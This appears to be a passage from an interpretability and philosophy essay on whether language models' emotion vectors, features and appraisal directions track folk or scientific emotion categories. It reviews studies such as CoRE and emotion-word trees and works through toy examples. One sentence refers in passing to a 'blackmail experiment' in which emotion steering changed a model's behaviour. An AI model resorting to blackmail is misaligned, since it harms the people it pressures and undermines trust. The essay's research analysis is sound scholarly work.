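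People can attribute a state to themselves without being in it. For example, a man may believe he is in a bad mood only because his partner says so. In principle, a language model could have many such beliefs about itself, all of them false. Williams cites the psychologists Itkes and Kron, who distinguish "semantic valence", stored knowledge of how good or bad something is, from "affective valence", the pleasant or unpleasant response itself.

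Claude's emotion vectors differ mainly along a dimension that matches human ratings of pleasantness, but we would expect that match whether the vectors represented judgements, attributions, a role or the model's own states. It is more informative that the model uses the same vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. Williams thinks this makes the vectors look more like beliefs about what somebody feels. This finding isn't conclusive, because people probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's. Still, it supports Goldenberg and Gross's conclusion better than their second premise does, because it doesn't depend on how uniform the vectors are.

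### How averaging produces one vector per word

A more basic problem with the second premise is that averaging the stories for each English word produces exactly one vector per word, however much the stories for that word differ.

Suppose a researcher has four stories about fear. Two are about a sudden fright and two are about a long worry. This time each activation has only two numbers, and she has already subtracted the average over all emotions. The fear vector is the average of the four stories:

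$$v_{\text{fear}} = \tfrac14\big[(6,1) + (6,-1) + (1,6) + (-1,6)\big] = (3,3).$$

| Story | Activation | Score on the fear vector |
|---|---|---|
| A hiker leaps back from a stick that looks like a snake | (6, 1) | 21 |
| A driver flinches as a lorry swerves towards her | (6, −1) | 15 |
| A shopkeeper lies awake over a tax inspection | (1, 6) | 21 |
| A woman worries about her pension | (−1, 6) | 15 |
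| Two friends quarrel over a bill | (2, −1) | 3 |
| A family returns from a funeral | (−2, 1) | −3 |

If she counts every score above 10 as fear, she classifies all six stories correctly. But the vector falls between the two groups of fear stories, and no story has an activation like (3, 3). The hiker's story is 7.1 units from the shopkeeper's and 4.5 from the quarrel, so grouping the stories by distance might not put the two kinds of fear together. The probe works because both kinds lie partly in the same direction, away from the other emotions.

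She might check the vector by splitting the stories in half and calculating it from each half. The hiker and pension stories give (2.5, 3.5), and the driver and shopkeeper stories give (3.5, 2.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.95. The result looks reliable because each half contains both kinds of fear, as would nearly any random half of 1,200 stories.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) ran this kind of check on 1,036 concepts in three models, using 500 stories for each side of a contrast in each half. Every concept's vector differed from its nearest neighbour by more than 2.4 times the estimated error in its direction. This is good evidence that the labels correspond to different directions. However, the toy fear vector would pass a similar test, so passing it doesn't show that the stories behind each label are alike.

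The average also depends on the mix of stories. If three-quarters of them were about sudden frights, the vector would be (4.5, 1.5). A typical fright, at (6, 0), would score 27 and a typical worry, at (0, 6), only 9, so the researcher's rule would miss the worry. This could matter for Claude's "afraid" vector. Most of the 100 story topics are domestic or professional, such as a rejected scholarship application or a neighbour's complaint about noise. Few involve sudden physical danger, so the vector may reflect the shopkeeper's kind of fear more than the hiker's.

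Goldenberg and Gross therefore compare an average in the model with individual cases in people. Researchers who average people's brain scans by emotion also get one pattern per emotion, so the consistency of Claude's vectors isn't evidence that they are concepts rather than states, or that fear and anger are discrete in the model.

The model has more than one direction per emotion word, since its vectors for a frightened speaker and a frightened listener are nearly unrelated. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses only third-person descriptions of emotions, because earlier work found that role-play and first-person writing can shift the direction. Both findings came from changing who has the emotion or how the text presents it, so they don't show whether different kinds of fear also have different directions.

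### Looking for variation inside one label

Researchers could test whether one average vector represents fear well by calculating a separate fear vector for each of the 100 topics and comparing them. The average would be a fair summary if the vectors all pointed roughly the same way, but not if they fell into two groups. Researchers could also group the individual fear stories by the distance between their vectors and see whether the same groups appear in new stories. These groups would have to be more distinct than those found in the stories for other words, because differences in setting or narrator could also produce clusters.

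*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) applied the first method to vectors built from five pairs of prompts. For one concept in one model, two of the five pairs disagreed with the rest in nearly every layer examined. A vector built without those two steered better than the average of all five in 67% of comparisons at the same layer and strength. A pilot test selected only 6 of 60 model-concept combinations for this treatment, so serious disagreement may be uncommon, at least among five similar pairs.

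An average can represent the individual directions much less well than in the toy example, where the cosine similarity is 0.71. *MAST* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and sorted the activations for each task into five clusters. The cosine similarity between the clusters' steering directions and the overall mean averaged 0.65 for counting objects and 0.36 for judging depth. Five equally long directions at right angles to one another would each have a similarity of about 0.45 to their mean, so the mean for depth summarised the clusters less well than if they had nothing in common.

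Neither result is about emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues clustered the 171 averaged vectors, not the individual stories. When they asked for ten groups, they got sensible ones, such as anger with hostility and frustration. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* found similar families in Gemma 2 27B, but about a third of the assignments changed with the random starting point. Much of the grouping was also present in the model's static token embeddings, before the model had processed any context. Clustering averaged vectors can't reveal variation among the stories, because averaging has already removed it.

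Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) come closest to the missing measurement in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*. They grouped the activations of seven open models on 36,308 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, without using the labels. They used k-means, which assigns each text to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving.

Sorting the comments into two groups gave the clearest separation in every model, and the groups largely divided positive comments from negative ones (78–84% correct when positive and negative comments count equally). Sorting them into 28 groups, one for each label, matched the labels poorly, with agreement peaking between 0.17 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Two comments with the same label fell into the same group only 14–18% of the time, compared with 5–6% for comments with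 different labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3% for comments with labels from different families.

Yet Iyer and colleagues report that simple probes trained on the labels could recover much of the fine-grained information. As in the toy example, the probes succeed although the texts don't form one group per label. The average activations for the 28 labels also spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, so the models represent more than the split into positive and negative.

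Comments labelled "fear" may be scattered because the models represent different kinds of fear, because the comments concern different subjects, or because readers mislabelled some of them. K-means also handles very uneven groups badly, and more than a third of the comments were neutral while only 39 were labelled "grief". It will also divide a continuous cloud of points in two, often across its longest dimension, so the two groups don't show a natural gap between positive and negative. The study is therefore better evidence against 28 neat clusters than for any particular set of narrower kinds.

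The everyday categories also influenced the supposedly label-free part of the study. The prompt asked the models to identify the emotion in each comment. Iyer and colleagues chose this set-up partly because it best matched the labels in a trial with one small model. They also concentrated on the layers that matched best. These choices should have favoured the 28 categories, which makes the weak match more notable.

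### Features learned without emotion labels

Another approach lets the model's activations determine the categories. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. *Position* (2025), a paper on using these networks for discovery, gives a common version of the method. If $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt version and $z$ the list of feature strengths, training minimises

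$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The network is given no definition of fear, so it might learn one feature that responds to both the hiker and the shopkeeper, or a separate feature for each.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) used this kind of network to split vectors made by averaging into new directions. The averages usually covered a broad mixture of concepts, and the new directions covered narrower parts of it. But in one model and layer, the average itself represented only cyberattacks. An average can therefore mix several concepts or be dominated by one of them, and we can't tell which from its name. The paper presents these results as proof that narrower directions exist, but doesn't claim that every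 one is meaningful.

Researchers reintroduce emotion labels when they choose which features to study. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) compared texts about eight chosen emotions with neutral texts. It kept 310 of 16,384 features, those that were strongly active on the emotional texts and almost inactive on the neutral ones. This rule could discard the features that an appraisal theorist would want. A feature for "someone else is responsible" might be part of how a model represents anger, but it would probably also respond to a neutral insurance report. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) also used sparse autoencoders and, according to Sofroniew and colleagues, found emotion features arranged by valence and arousal.

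Even a study described as label-free may start from emotion words. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) finds a direction for valence without labelling any text as positive or negative, but it starts with nine emotion names and about 450 sentences written for them. The direction is the one along which the averages for the nine emotions differ most. This is evidence that valence is a prominent difference among those nine emotions, but it can't show whether the model would have divided emotional text into the same nine groups.

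Researchers also reintroduce emotion labels when they name features. They usually read the passages where a feature is most active and describe what those passages have in common, so a feature that responds to threats of loss might be named "fear". Those passages can be misleading. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, at least 52% of the emotion vectors were most active on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even in documents that contained a vector's emotion word, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time.

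Researchers also choose the number of features, and a larger number tends to split one feature into several more specific ones. A sparse autoencoder can reveal distinctions that averaging hides, but it doesn't establish how many kinds of fear there are. Some newer methods avoid the choice between one direction and many small features. *MAxBench* (2026) describes one that treats activations as belonging to local regions, each with its own centre and internal dimensions. This would suit Zare's view that fear is a family of context-dependent states rather than a fixed vector. Researchers could then test whether the hiker and the shopkeeper fall into the same region.

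### Whether anything marks emotions off as a class

A further assumption is that the 171 words belong to one category. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they chose to focus on emotions, although language models presumably also represent other human conditions, such as hunger, fatigue and disorientation. Their list leaves out "hungry" but includes "tired", "weary", "worn out" and "disoriented", as well as "lazy" and "patient", which more often describe a person's character. The method produced a vector for each of these six words, just as it did for "afraid" and "sad".

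The researchers accept that their method would work for other concepts, and they don't claim that the model represents emotions more strongly or in a special way. They chose emotions for the practical reason that chatbots often express enthusiasm or concern, but seldom claim to be hungry unless they are playing a role. This choice is reasonable, but it means the study wasn't designed to find out whether the model separates emotions from other conditions.

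Theories of emotion would draw the boundary in different places. In Russell's theory, tiredness is a clear case of core affect because it is a state of low activation, but a basic-emotion theorist would leave it out. To test whether and where the model separates emotions from other states, researchers could write stories about hungry, thirsty and aching characters in the same way and check whether the resulting vectors are separate from the emotion vectors. They could also repeat the blackmail experiment with the new vectors. If the "hungry" vector changed the model's behaviour about as much as the "sad" vector does, there would be little reason to think that the model treats emotions as a separate class.

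## Comparing models with people: appraisals, hierarchies, languages and brains

An average vector for fear does not show how much cases of fear differ from one another. Researchers can study that variation without looking inside a model by asking people and models the same questions about the same situations. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) does this with a benchmark called CoRE. The paper reports that models separate emotions more sharply than people do and treat cases of the same emotion as more alike.

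### How CoRE compares people with models

The appraisal questions come from Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study. The researchers took situations that people had described in that study, had GPT-4o write more like them, and asked eight students to reject or replace the poor ones. They kept 270 scenarios for 15 emotions, including anger, fear and sadness, but also boredom, interest and "challenge".

The researchers asked each reader to imagine that the event had recently happened to them and told them which emotion they had felt. The reader then answered 17 questions on 11-point scales, such as how pleasant the situation was, how much someone else controlled it and whether they felt cheated. The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States to rate 30 scenarios each and excluded those who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions. The remaining 41 provided an average of 3.7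 ratings per scenario. Eight models from six developers, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question about every scenario.

The 17 answers make each scenario a point in a 17-dimensional space, and each emotion is a cloud of about 18 points. To measure the distance between two clouds, the researchers used the Wasserstein-2 distance. For clouds of equal size, this means pairing off their points so that the squared distances are as small as possible overall:

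$$W_2(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{\pi} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - y_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 } .$$

Suppose there were only one question, and the two guilt scenarios scored 2 and 6 while the two shame scenarios scored 3 and 9. The best pairing matches 2 with 3 and 6 with 9. The squared distances are 1 and 9, which average 5, so the clouds are √5 ≈ 2.24 apart.

The between-emotion distance is the average of this figure over all 105 pairs of emotions. To get the within-emotion distance, the researchers split each emotion's scenarios into random halves, measured the distance between the halves, and averaged the results over 30 splits and all 15 emotions. Someone who appraises every guilt scenario in nearly the same way has a small within-emotion distance for guilt.

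| Measure | People | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Between-emotion distance | 4.65 | 5.31–5.44 |
| Within-emotion distance | 3.60 | 2.15–2.80 |
| Between divided by within | 1.29 | 1.90–2.53 |
| Recovering the emotion from the ratings (F1) | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 |

The first two rows are closely linked because the researchers rescaled the answers to give each question the same total variation, so less variation within emotions means more between them. People's ratio of 1.29 understates how well they separate emotions. The within-emotion figure comes from comparing clouds of about nine points, while the between-emotion figure comes from clouds of about 18. Smaller clouds lie further apart by chance, so the ratio would be below 1 if the 15 emotions didn't differ at all.

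People's and models' ratings of emotions share the same coarse structure. Pleasantness dominates the largest component of both, and emotions of opposite valence are further apart than emotions of the same valence by similar factors (1.45 for people and 1.39–1.51 for the models). The second component reflects effort in people but responsibility and control in models. Differences in who was responsible barely affected the distance between emotions in people's ratings (a factor of 1.06, which could be chance), but had a larger effect in the models' ratings (1.11–1.19). Appraisal theorists use responsibility to separate guilt from anger, so the models' ratings are closer to appraisal theory here than people's are.

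The F1 scores measure how well a classifier identified the emotion from the 17 answers, where guessing would score about 0.07. Using people's ratings, it mistook half of the disgust scenarios for contempt and 47% of the shame scenarios for guilt, compared with 17% and 23% using the models' ratings. The researchers also asked both people and models which questions best distinguish two emotions, such as happiness and pride. The models' rankings partly matched the differences in their own earlier ratings, with average correlations from 0.24 to 0.55, but people's rankings hardly matched theirs (0.06). The researchers suggest that people may lack insight into how they make such judgements.

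Models also agreed with one another more than people did. For the same emotion, two models' clouds were 2.37 apart on average, while those of two random groups of about five people were 4.14 apart. Models from the same developer were not detectably more alike than models from different developers, so the researchers suspect that the similarity comes from the text all the models learned from.

The researchers followed one open model, Olmo 3 7B, through six stages of training to see when the pattern appears. At the pretraining stage, its within-emotion distance was already smaller than people's, but it also separated the emotions less than people do. This result is weak evidence of tidy categories, because a model that gives much the same answer to everything would also produce it. Separation increased most during mid-training, a later phase with more text that involves reasoning. Training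 the model as an assistant then made little difference.

### How much of the difference is real

The prompt named the emotion, so a model could have based its answer on typical guilt and made little use of the situation. The researchers tested this by removing the emotion word from the models' prompts, but not from people's. The published ratios, averaged over the eight models, fell from 2.24 to 1.74, compared with 1.31 for people in this test. Naming the emotion therefore accounts for more than half of the original gap between models and people. People might also have given more varied answers without the word, but nobody tested this.

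When the prompt left out the emotion word, the models often described a different emotion from the intended one. A separate model matched their descriptions of how they would feel to the intended emotion for only 53% of scenarios on average. No model described any contempt scenario as contempt, although contempt was among the emotions they separated best when the prompt named it. A model can evidently be very consistent about what "contempt" involves and still not apply the word to situations that human checkers accepted as examples of it. When the researchers kept only the scenarios for which each model had described the intended emotion, the models' ratios were 1.51–1.85, compared with 1.24–1.33 for people on the same scenarios.

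Disagreement among the human raters is a more serious difficulty. The reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.441, on a scale where 1 means that a new set of raters would give the same averages. More than half of the variation in the averages therefore depended on who rated each scenario. Much of this came from consistent differences between people rather than carelessness. How participants differed from the others on half of their scenarios correlated at 0.66 with how they differed on the rest, so some people may, for example, habitually blame themselves. Because different people rated different scenarios, these personal differences make the scenarios for one emotion look more varied than they would to any one person.

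The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. One was to add random error to the models' ratings to match the error in the human averages. This lowered the models' ratios to 1.51–1.80 and removed about 60% of the average gap. Every model's between-emotion distance remained significantly larger than people's, but QwQ 32B's within-emotion distance was significantly smaller in only three of five runs. The classifier results changed less, with 73% of the average gap remaining.

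They also estimated the ratio that people would reach with an unlimited number of raters. It rose from 1.09 with one rater per scenario to 1.29 with all of them, and they extrapolated to 1.39 by assuming that the squared within-emotion distance follows

$$W_{\text{within}}^2(k) = A + \frac{B}{k}$$

for $k$ raters. This estimate is probably too low. If the formula were right, the squared distance would fall at a constant rate as $1/k$ shrinks, but in the published figures it falls more than twice as fast between three raters and the full panel as it does between one rater and two. Continuing at the faster rate puts people's ratio at roughly 1.55. (This is separate arithmetic and not a result from the paper.) The lowest model ratio, at 1.90, is still higher.

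Even a perfect average of many people's ratings wouldn't be the same as one person's, and each model is more like one person. Ideally, each person would rate all 270 scenarios, but that would take 4,590 answers. The participants each gave 510, and the median time in a pilot was an hour, or about seven seconds per answer, so some of the irregularity in their ratings may just be due to haste.

The researchers also asked the models to answer as different people. Descriptions of people from five countries produced no detectable change. Personality descriptions, such as "disagreeable" or "anxious", lowered the ratio in every model, but in 81% of cases they also moved the ratings further from those of the human participants. This suggests that a model can't easily stand in for a varied population, though it may only show that models are bad at imitating individuals.

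The direction of the result seems fairly secure, because it holds in each of these checks. Its size is much less certain, because removing the emotion word and matching the raters' error each eliminate more than half of the gap in the ratio, and the researchers report no test that does both.

### A tidied version of the folk scheme

If the result stands, the models have learned a neater set of categories than ordinary speakers use. A typical case of guilt, for example, is unpleasant and the person's own fault. But English speakers also readily call it guilt when someone feels bad for surviving an accident that killed a friend, or for enjoying a holiday while a parent is ill. A model with the neater category might still use the right word for the survivor, but appraise her as though she had done something wrong.

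The models' sharply bounded categories match neither ordinary usage, in which categories have clear examples and fuzzy borders, nor a scientific taxonomy. The 15 categories in CoRE are English words, and sharpening their borders doesn't move them to where a theory would put them. Scarantino, for instance, wants to split fear into narrower kinds, and a model that appraises all fear scenarios alike does the opposite. A basic-emotion theorist might welcome sharp categories, but the three that the models separated best (challenge, boredom and contempt) are not among the five emotions that such theorists broadly agree on.

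The researchers suggest that when many people write about an emotion, their descriptions converge on its typical causes. A model trained on those descriptions would learn typical cases well but unusual ones poorly. They also warn that a user who says she feels guilty may get advice that suits the usual pattern of guilt rather than her own.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Iyer and colleagues, who found that models' activations on Reddit comments didn't form neat groups for each emotion label. Activations on real comments also reflect topic, style and much else, while CoRE records only 17 answers about scenarios chosen to be clear. A model could process emotional text in a varied way and still give textbook answers when asked about an emotion by name. CoRE measures those answers and doesn't identify the internal directions that produce them.

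### Changing a model's appraisals

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of appraisals in the activations of ten language models. They used 6,800 short accounts of emotional events. The writers themselves, rather than later readers, had labelled each account with one of 13 emotions and rated their experience on 23 appraisals. For each model, the researchers analysed only the accounts for which it chose the same emotion as the writer, which left at least 2,700.

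The researchers first located the layers where the model determines the emotion. Using a method called activation patching, they copied activations from one account, say about guilt, into the model while it processed another, say about sadness, and checked whether its answer changed to "guilt". Copying the output of the attention units had this effect mainly in the middle layers, which were layers 9 to 11 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. In that model, a probe for emotion stopped improving at about layer 10. The model began to attend to the emotionally important words at around the same depth.

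They then fitted a direction $v_a$ for each appraisal, so that an activation's score on the direction predicted the writer's rating. Appraisals tend to occur together, since unpleasant events are often unfair as well. To isolate one appraisal, Tak and colleagues removed everything its direction shared with the other 22:

$$z_a = v_a - P_{-a}\,v_a ,$$

where $P_{-a}v_a$ is the part of $v_a$ that a combination of the other directions can reproduce. If the direction for unpleasantness were (2, 1) and the only other direction were (1, 0), for example, this would leave (0, 1).

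Adding these isolated directions at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B changed the emotion the model named, mostly as appraisal theory predicts. Increasing "other-agency", the appraisal that someone else caused the event, made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it made "guilt" more frequent. Increasing pleasantness led to more answers of "joy" and "pride". The same changes gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones.

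Tak and colleagues report conflicting results for raising the appraisals of pleasantness and other-agency together. Their main text reports more pride and no joy, but the caption of the matching figure reports more joy. More joy would fit appraisal theory, whereas more pride would count against it, because people normally feel pride about something they did themselves.

This is the most direct evidence that a model uses appraisal-like information to choose an emotion, though the steering experiments used only one very small model. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may be correlated with emotions in the model without causing them. The experiment also can't distinguish appraisal theory from the everyday meanings of English emotion words, because "guilt" and "anger" already imply who was responsible. Tak and colleagues recorded only which emotion word the model chose, so they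 would have missed a change in appraisal that left the word the same, such as blaming a neighbour instead of the rain.

### Trees of emotion words

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models with an explicitly folk classification, Shaver and colleagues' tree of 135 emotion words, in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions of emotional situations, added "The emotion in this sentence is" after each one, and recorded the probability a model assigned to each of the 135 words coming next.

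For every pair of words they calculated $C_{ab}$, which is high when the model tends to find both words likely in the same situations. They made $b$ the parent of $a$ if

$$\frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}} > t \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ib}} < \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}} ,$$

where $t$ is a threshold they chose. Suppose "optimism" has a total of 10, of which 6 comes from its overlap with "joy", and "joy" has a total of 60. The overlap makes up 60% of the total for "optimism" but only 10% of the total for "joy", so with a threshold of 30%, joy becomes the parent of optimism.

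GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced no meaningful tree. Llama 3.1 produced larger and deeper trees as it grew from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Words from the same group in Shaver's classification mostly ended up under the same parent. Okawa and colleagues call this a qualitative match in their main text, and compare the trees' growth with model size to the way children learn to make finer distinctions between emotions as they grow up.

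The groups are more convincing than the levels. Both fractions in the second condition have the same numerator, so the condition only requires the parent to have a larger total than the child. A word can have a larger total because it covers more kinds of case or because the model uses it more often. "Joy" might become the parent of "jubilation" mainly because it is a more common word.

In a second test, GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of the 135 words, without using the word itself, and Llama 405B tried to name the emotion. Llama chose the exact word for 15.2% of the scenarios and a word from the right one of six broad groups for 87.1%. Random guessing would find the exact word less than 1% of the time, and always choosing a sadness word would find the right group about 27% of the time. Llama therefore usually identifies the broad group, the level that Shaver and colleagues called basic,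 but it often chooses a different specific word from GPT-4o's. People may also disagree on the specific words, since many are near-synonyms.

The model's choice of word also depended on the persona it was given. When Okawa and colleagues asked it to answer as a physically disabled person, it wrongly chose "frustration" for 26.5% of all emotions. When asked to answer as an Asian person, it often replaced anger, fear and sadness with "shame". A model that learns folk categories from text may therefore also learn folk beliefs about which groups feel which emotions.

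These findings concern everyday vocabulary. Okawa and colleagues gave the model a list of English emotion words and compared the result with English speakers' groupings, so the method couldn't have found a category that English doesn't name. They also applied the method to words for wine aromas, which suggests it recovers the structure of vocabularies in general.

### Whose folk categories

Ordinary English is only one possible source of folk categories. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* compared English with Chinese in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For each of 26 emotions, the researchers took words that people associate with its name, such as "joyful" for "joy", from separate English and Chinese collections of word associations. They ran these words through a sparse autoencoder, kept up to ten whose features were most like those of the emotion's name, and pooled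 all the features that the kept words activated.

In Gemma, this gave 8,249 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese. The autoencoder had only about 16,000 features, so roughly half of them counted as part of the emotion space in each language. Many of these presumably have little to do with emotion.

The researchers next reduced the features to three dimensions, using 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words. Every dimension correlated with human ratings of both pleasantness and arousal in both languages. But the method that produced the dimensions used the emotion labels as well as the features, and those labels already separate joy from sadness. The map can therefore show that the features contain information about the labels, but not that the model would have arranged the words this way by itself.

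A match between English and Chinese in this study also doesn't show that the model has learned categories common to all people. The researchers applied the same 26 categories to both languages, so they could not have found a Chinese category with no English counterpart. They mention emotion words that are hard to translate, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, but their method has no separate categories for such words. We would also expect two separate folk vocabularies to share an arrangement by pleasantness and arousal, because Jackson and colleagues found it in every language family they studied.

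A better test would use emotions that two languages group differently. For example, one language might link grief to regret and the other to anxiety. If the model represents grief as closer to regret in the first language and closer to anxiety in the second, it has learned each community's own categories. If it represents grief the same way in both, it may have a more general scheme, or it may be applying English categories to every language because it learned from more English text.

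### Matching brain activity

The comparisons so far rely on words or ratings. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with brain scans. The study used 2,180 emotional videos for which earlier studies had collected ratings on 34 emotion categories and 14 dimensions, as well as brain activity from five viewers. Two models repeatedly chose the odd one out of three videos. Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, watched the videos and made 7.1 million choices, while Llama 3.1 read written descriptions of them and made 5.5 million.

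Each model's choices yielded a 30-dimensional space in which videos that the model seldom separated lie close together. These spaces were then compared with brain activity to test whether videos that lie close together also produce similar activity. The multimodal model's space matched the brain better than the language-only model's space and the spaces built from human ratings, including one that combined both kinds of rating. At some points in the brain, its score was up to 160% of the score for the best human space.

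Du and colleagues conclude that large numbers of similarity judgements capture the brain's organisation of emotion better than rating scales can. But they simulated the human judgements in this comparison from the earlier ratings, so they compared a model's judgements with human ratings in another form. Judgements from people who actually chose the odd one out might have matched the brain data as well as the model's did, or better.

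The multimodal model could also have an advantage that has little to do with emotion, because it processed the same images that people saw in the scanner, and the videos differ in content as well as feeling. One of the components it shared with the language model responds to cute animals, and another of its components responds to extreme sports. The areas where it did especially well include high-level visual cortex and a region that processes motion, though they also include areas involved in understanding other people. The natural comparison is a space built from the videos' visual content without reference to emotion. If that space matched the brain equally well, the result would reflect visual processing rather than emotion.

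Everyday categories don't seem to explain the advantage. A simple classifier proposed three of the 34 categories for each video. Its proposals included the category that people had rated highest for 70% of videos when it used the multimodal model's space, and for 72% when it used the language-only model's. The figure was 99% for the space built from people's category ratings, yet that space matched the brain less well than the multimodal model's. Many components in both models' spaces correlated with both categories and dimensions. One, for example, combined horror with a sense of things getting worse. Du and colleagues take this as support for a theory that treats emotions as blends in a space with many dimensions. But they counted a component as interpretable if it correlated with any human rating at more than 0.1, which is a very lenient threshold.

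### Which results could favour a scientific scheme

Of these studies, only the brain comparison uses a standard that doesn't come from people's words or ratings, so in principle it could support categories that English speakers don't use. It would have to rule out visual content as the explanation and show that some other grouping of the videos predicts brain activity better than the everyday one. Even that result might be inconclusive, because viewers probably apply everyday emotion concepts while they watch, and their brain activity may partly reflect this.

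Tak and colleagues' method could also provide evidence for a scientific scheme, but their present results fit everyday English equally well. The trees and the comparison of English with Chinese both start from lists of emotion words, so they can show at most how closely a model follows a folk vocabulary. CoRE gives some evidence that models depart from ordinary usage, but only by making everyday categories neater.

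A stronger test would use cases that the everyday emotion word and the appraisal profile group differently. For example, one man is angry at the rain for spoiling his picnic, a second is angry at a neighbour for spoiling it, and a third is sad about the rain. Everyday English groups the two angry men together. Grouping by blame alone would put the first and third together, because neither has anyone to blame. Researchers could use many such triplets, matched for wording and intensity of feeling, to test which grouping a model's activations follow. Steering along the other-agency direction would then show whether the model's replies depend on that direction.

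## What makes a concept refer to one category rather than another

Suppose researchers tested a model on the three men with spoiled picnics, and it grouped together the two whom English speakers call angry. This would show how the model sorts the cases, but not what its concept of anger refers to, because people can misapply a concept without changing what it refers to. A woman who calls an elm a beech is mistaken, but she couldn't be if her word "beech" referred to whatever trees she applied it to. English speakers might likewise be wrong to call both men angry, if anger turned out to be something that only one of them has.

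Philosophers disagree about what fixes the reference of a word or concept. It might depend on the speaker's beliefs, the history of the word, or the information an internal state carries. These accounts often lead to the same answer for people but can lead to different answers for a language model. They also apply differently to an emotion word in a model's reply than to an emotion vector inside the model.

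### Beliefs and typical examples

On the descriptive account, a word refers to whatever fits the beliefs that speakers associate with it. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* gives the example of the name "Barack Obama", which refers to Obama because the many things people have learned about him from the news are true of him and not of Hillary Clinton. John Searle allowed for some errors by requiring only that the referent fit most of the beliefs, or the most important ones.

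The beliefs that determine what "fear" refers to might be that a frightened person expects harm, has a racing heart and wants to get away. If people think in typical examples instead, as Fehr's studies suggest, "fear" refers to whatever is similar enough to those examples. In both versions, fear is a folk category, because ordinary people's beliefs or examples set its boundary. A biologist could discover what causes fear, but could not show that someone who fits those beliefs or examples, such as a shopkeeper lying awake over a tax inspection, is not afraid.

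The account also implies that a model with different beliefs has a different concept. The CoRE benchmark suggested that models have a tidier idea of guilt than people do. If a model's concept covers only people who did something wrong, it refers to something narrower than guilt, and leaving out the survivor of an accident is not a mistake by the standard of that concept.

The stories used to build a vector can serve as its typical examples, even though the vector has no beliefs. The vector would then refer to whatever resembles those stories closely enough. Without a standard like this, it could never misclassify anything. In the original worked example, a contented walk under the stars scored 10 on the fear vector. If the vector referred to everything with a high score, the walk would be a case of fear.

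Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt one of his examples. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only real belief about Peano therefore fits Gödel, but when he repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

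This objection is weaker for emotion words. Luke can use "Peano" while knowing almost nothing about Peano, but we would hardly say that someone understood "fear" if she knew no typical cases of it.

### History and deference

Kripke's alternative starts with an act of naming. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and others pick it up from the friends. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to that person even if everything she believes about him is false.

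Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about kinds of things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, which he called XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Their words still referred to different liquids, because people on each planet had originally applied the word to samples of a different liquid.

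Putnam also noted that people rely on experts. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she means whatever trees the experts call elms. Philosophers call this deference. Tyler Burge extended the point to thoughts. In his example, a patient who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the patient had held a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief involving a private concept that also covered thighs. If he had grown up in a community where doctors also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, the same words would have expressed a different, true belief, even though nothing inside him would have differed.

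"Water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew what water was made of, so the nature of the substance people called "water" fixed the word's reference. Doctors' usage determines what "arthritis" refers to, and the conditions it covers need not share one nature. Gout and rheumatoid arthritis have different causes, but doctors count both as arthritis. So even when speakers defer completely to experts about a word, it may not refer to a natural kind.

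If "fear" works like "water", it refers to whatever was common to the episodes people first used it for, perhaps a brain mechanism that nobody has identified yet. English speakers would then be wrong to call a state "fear" if that mechanism were absent. If "fear" works like "arthritis", experts determine what it refers to. Otherwise, it refers to the folk category, because the word comes from ordinary people's practice of calling certain states "fear".

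A vector doesn't have this kind of history, since researchers only attach the label "afraid" to it afterwards.

### Information and function

A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them. Fred Dretske proposed that a signal $r$ carries the information that something is $F$ if, given the background conditions,

$$P(F \mid r) = 1 .$$

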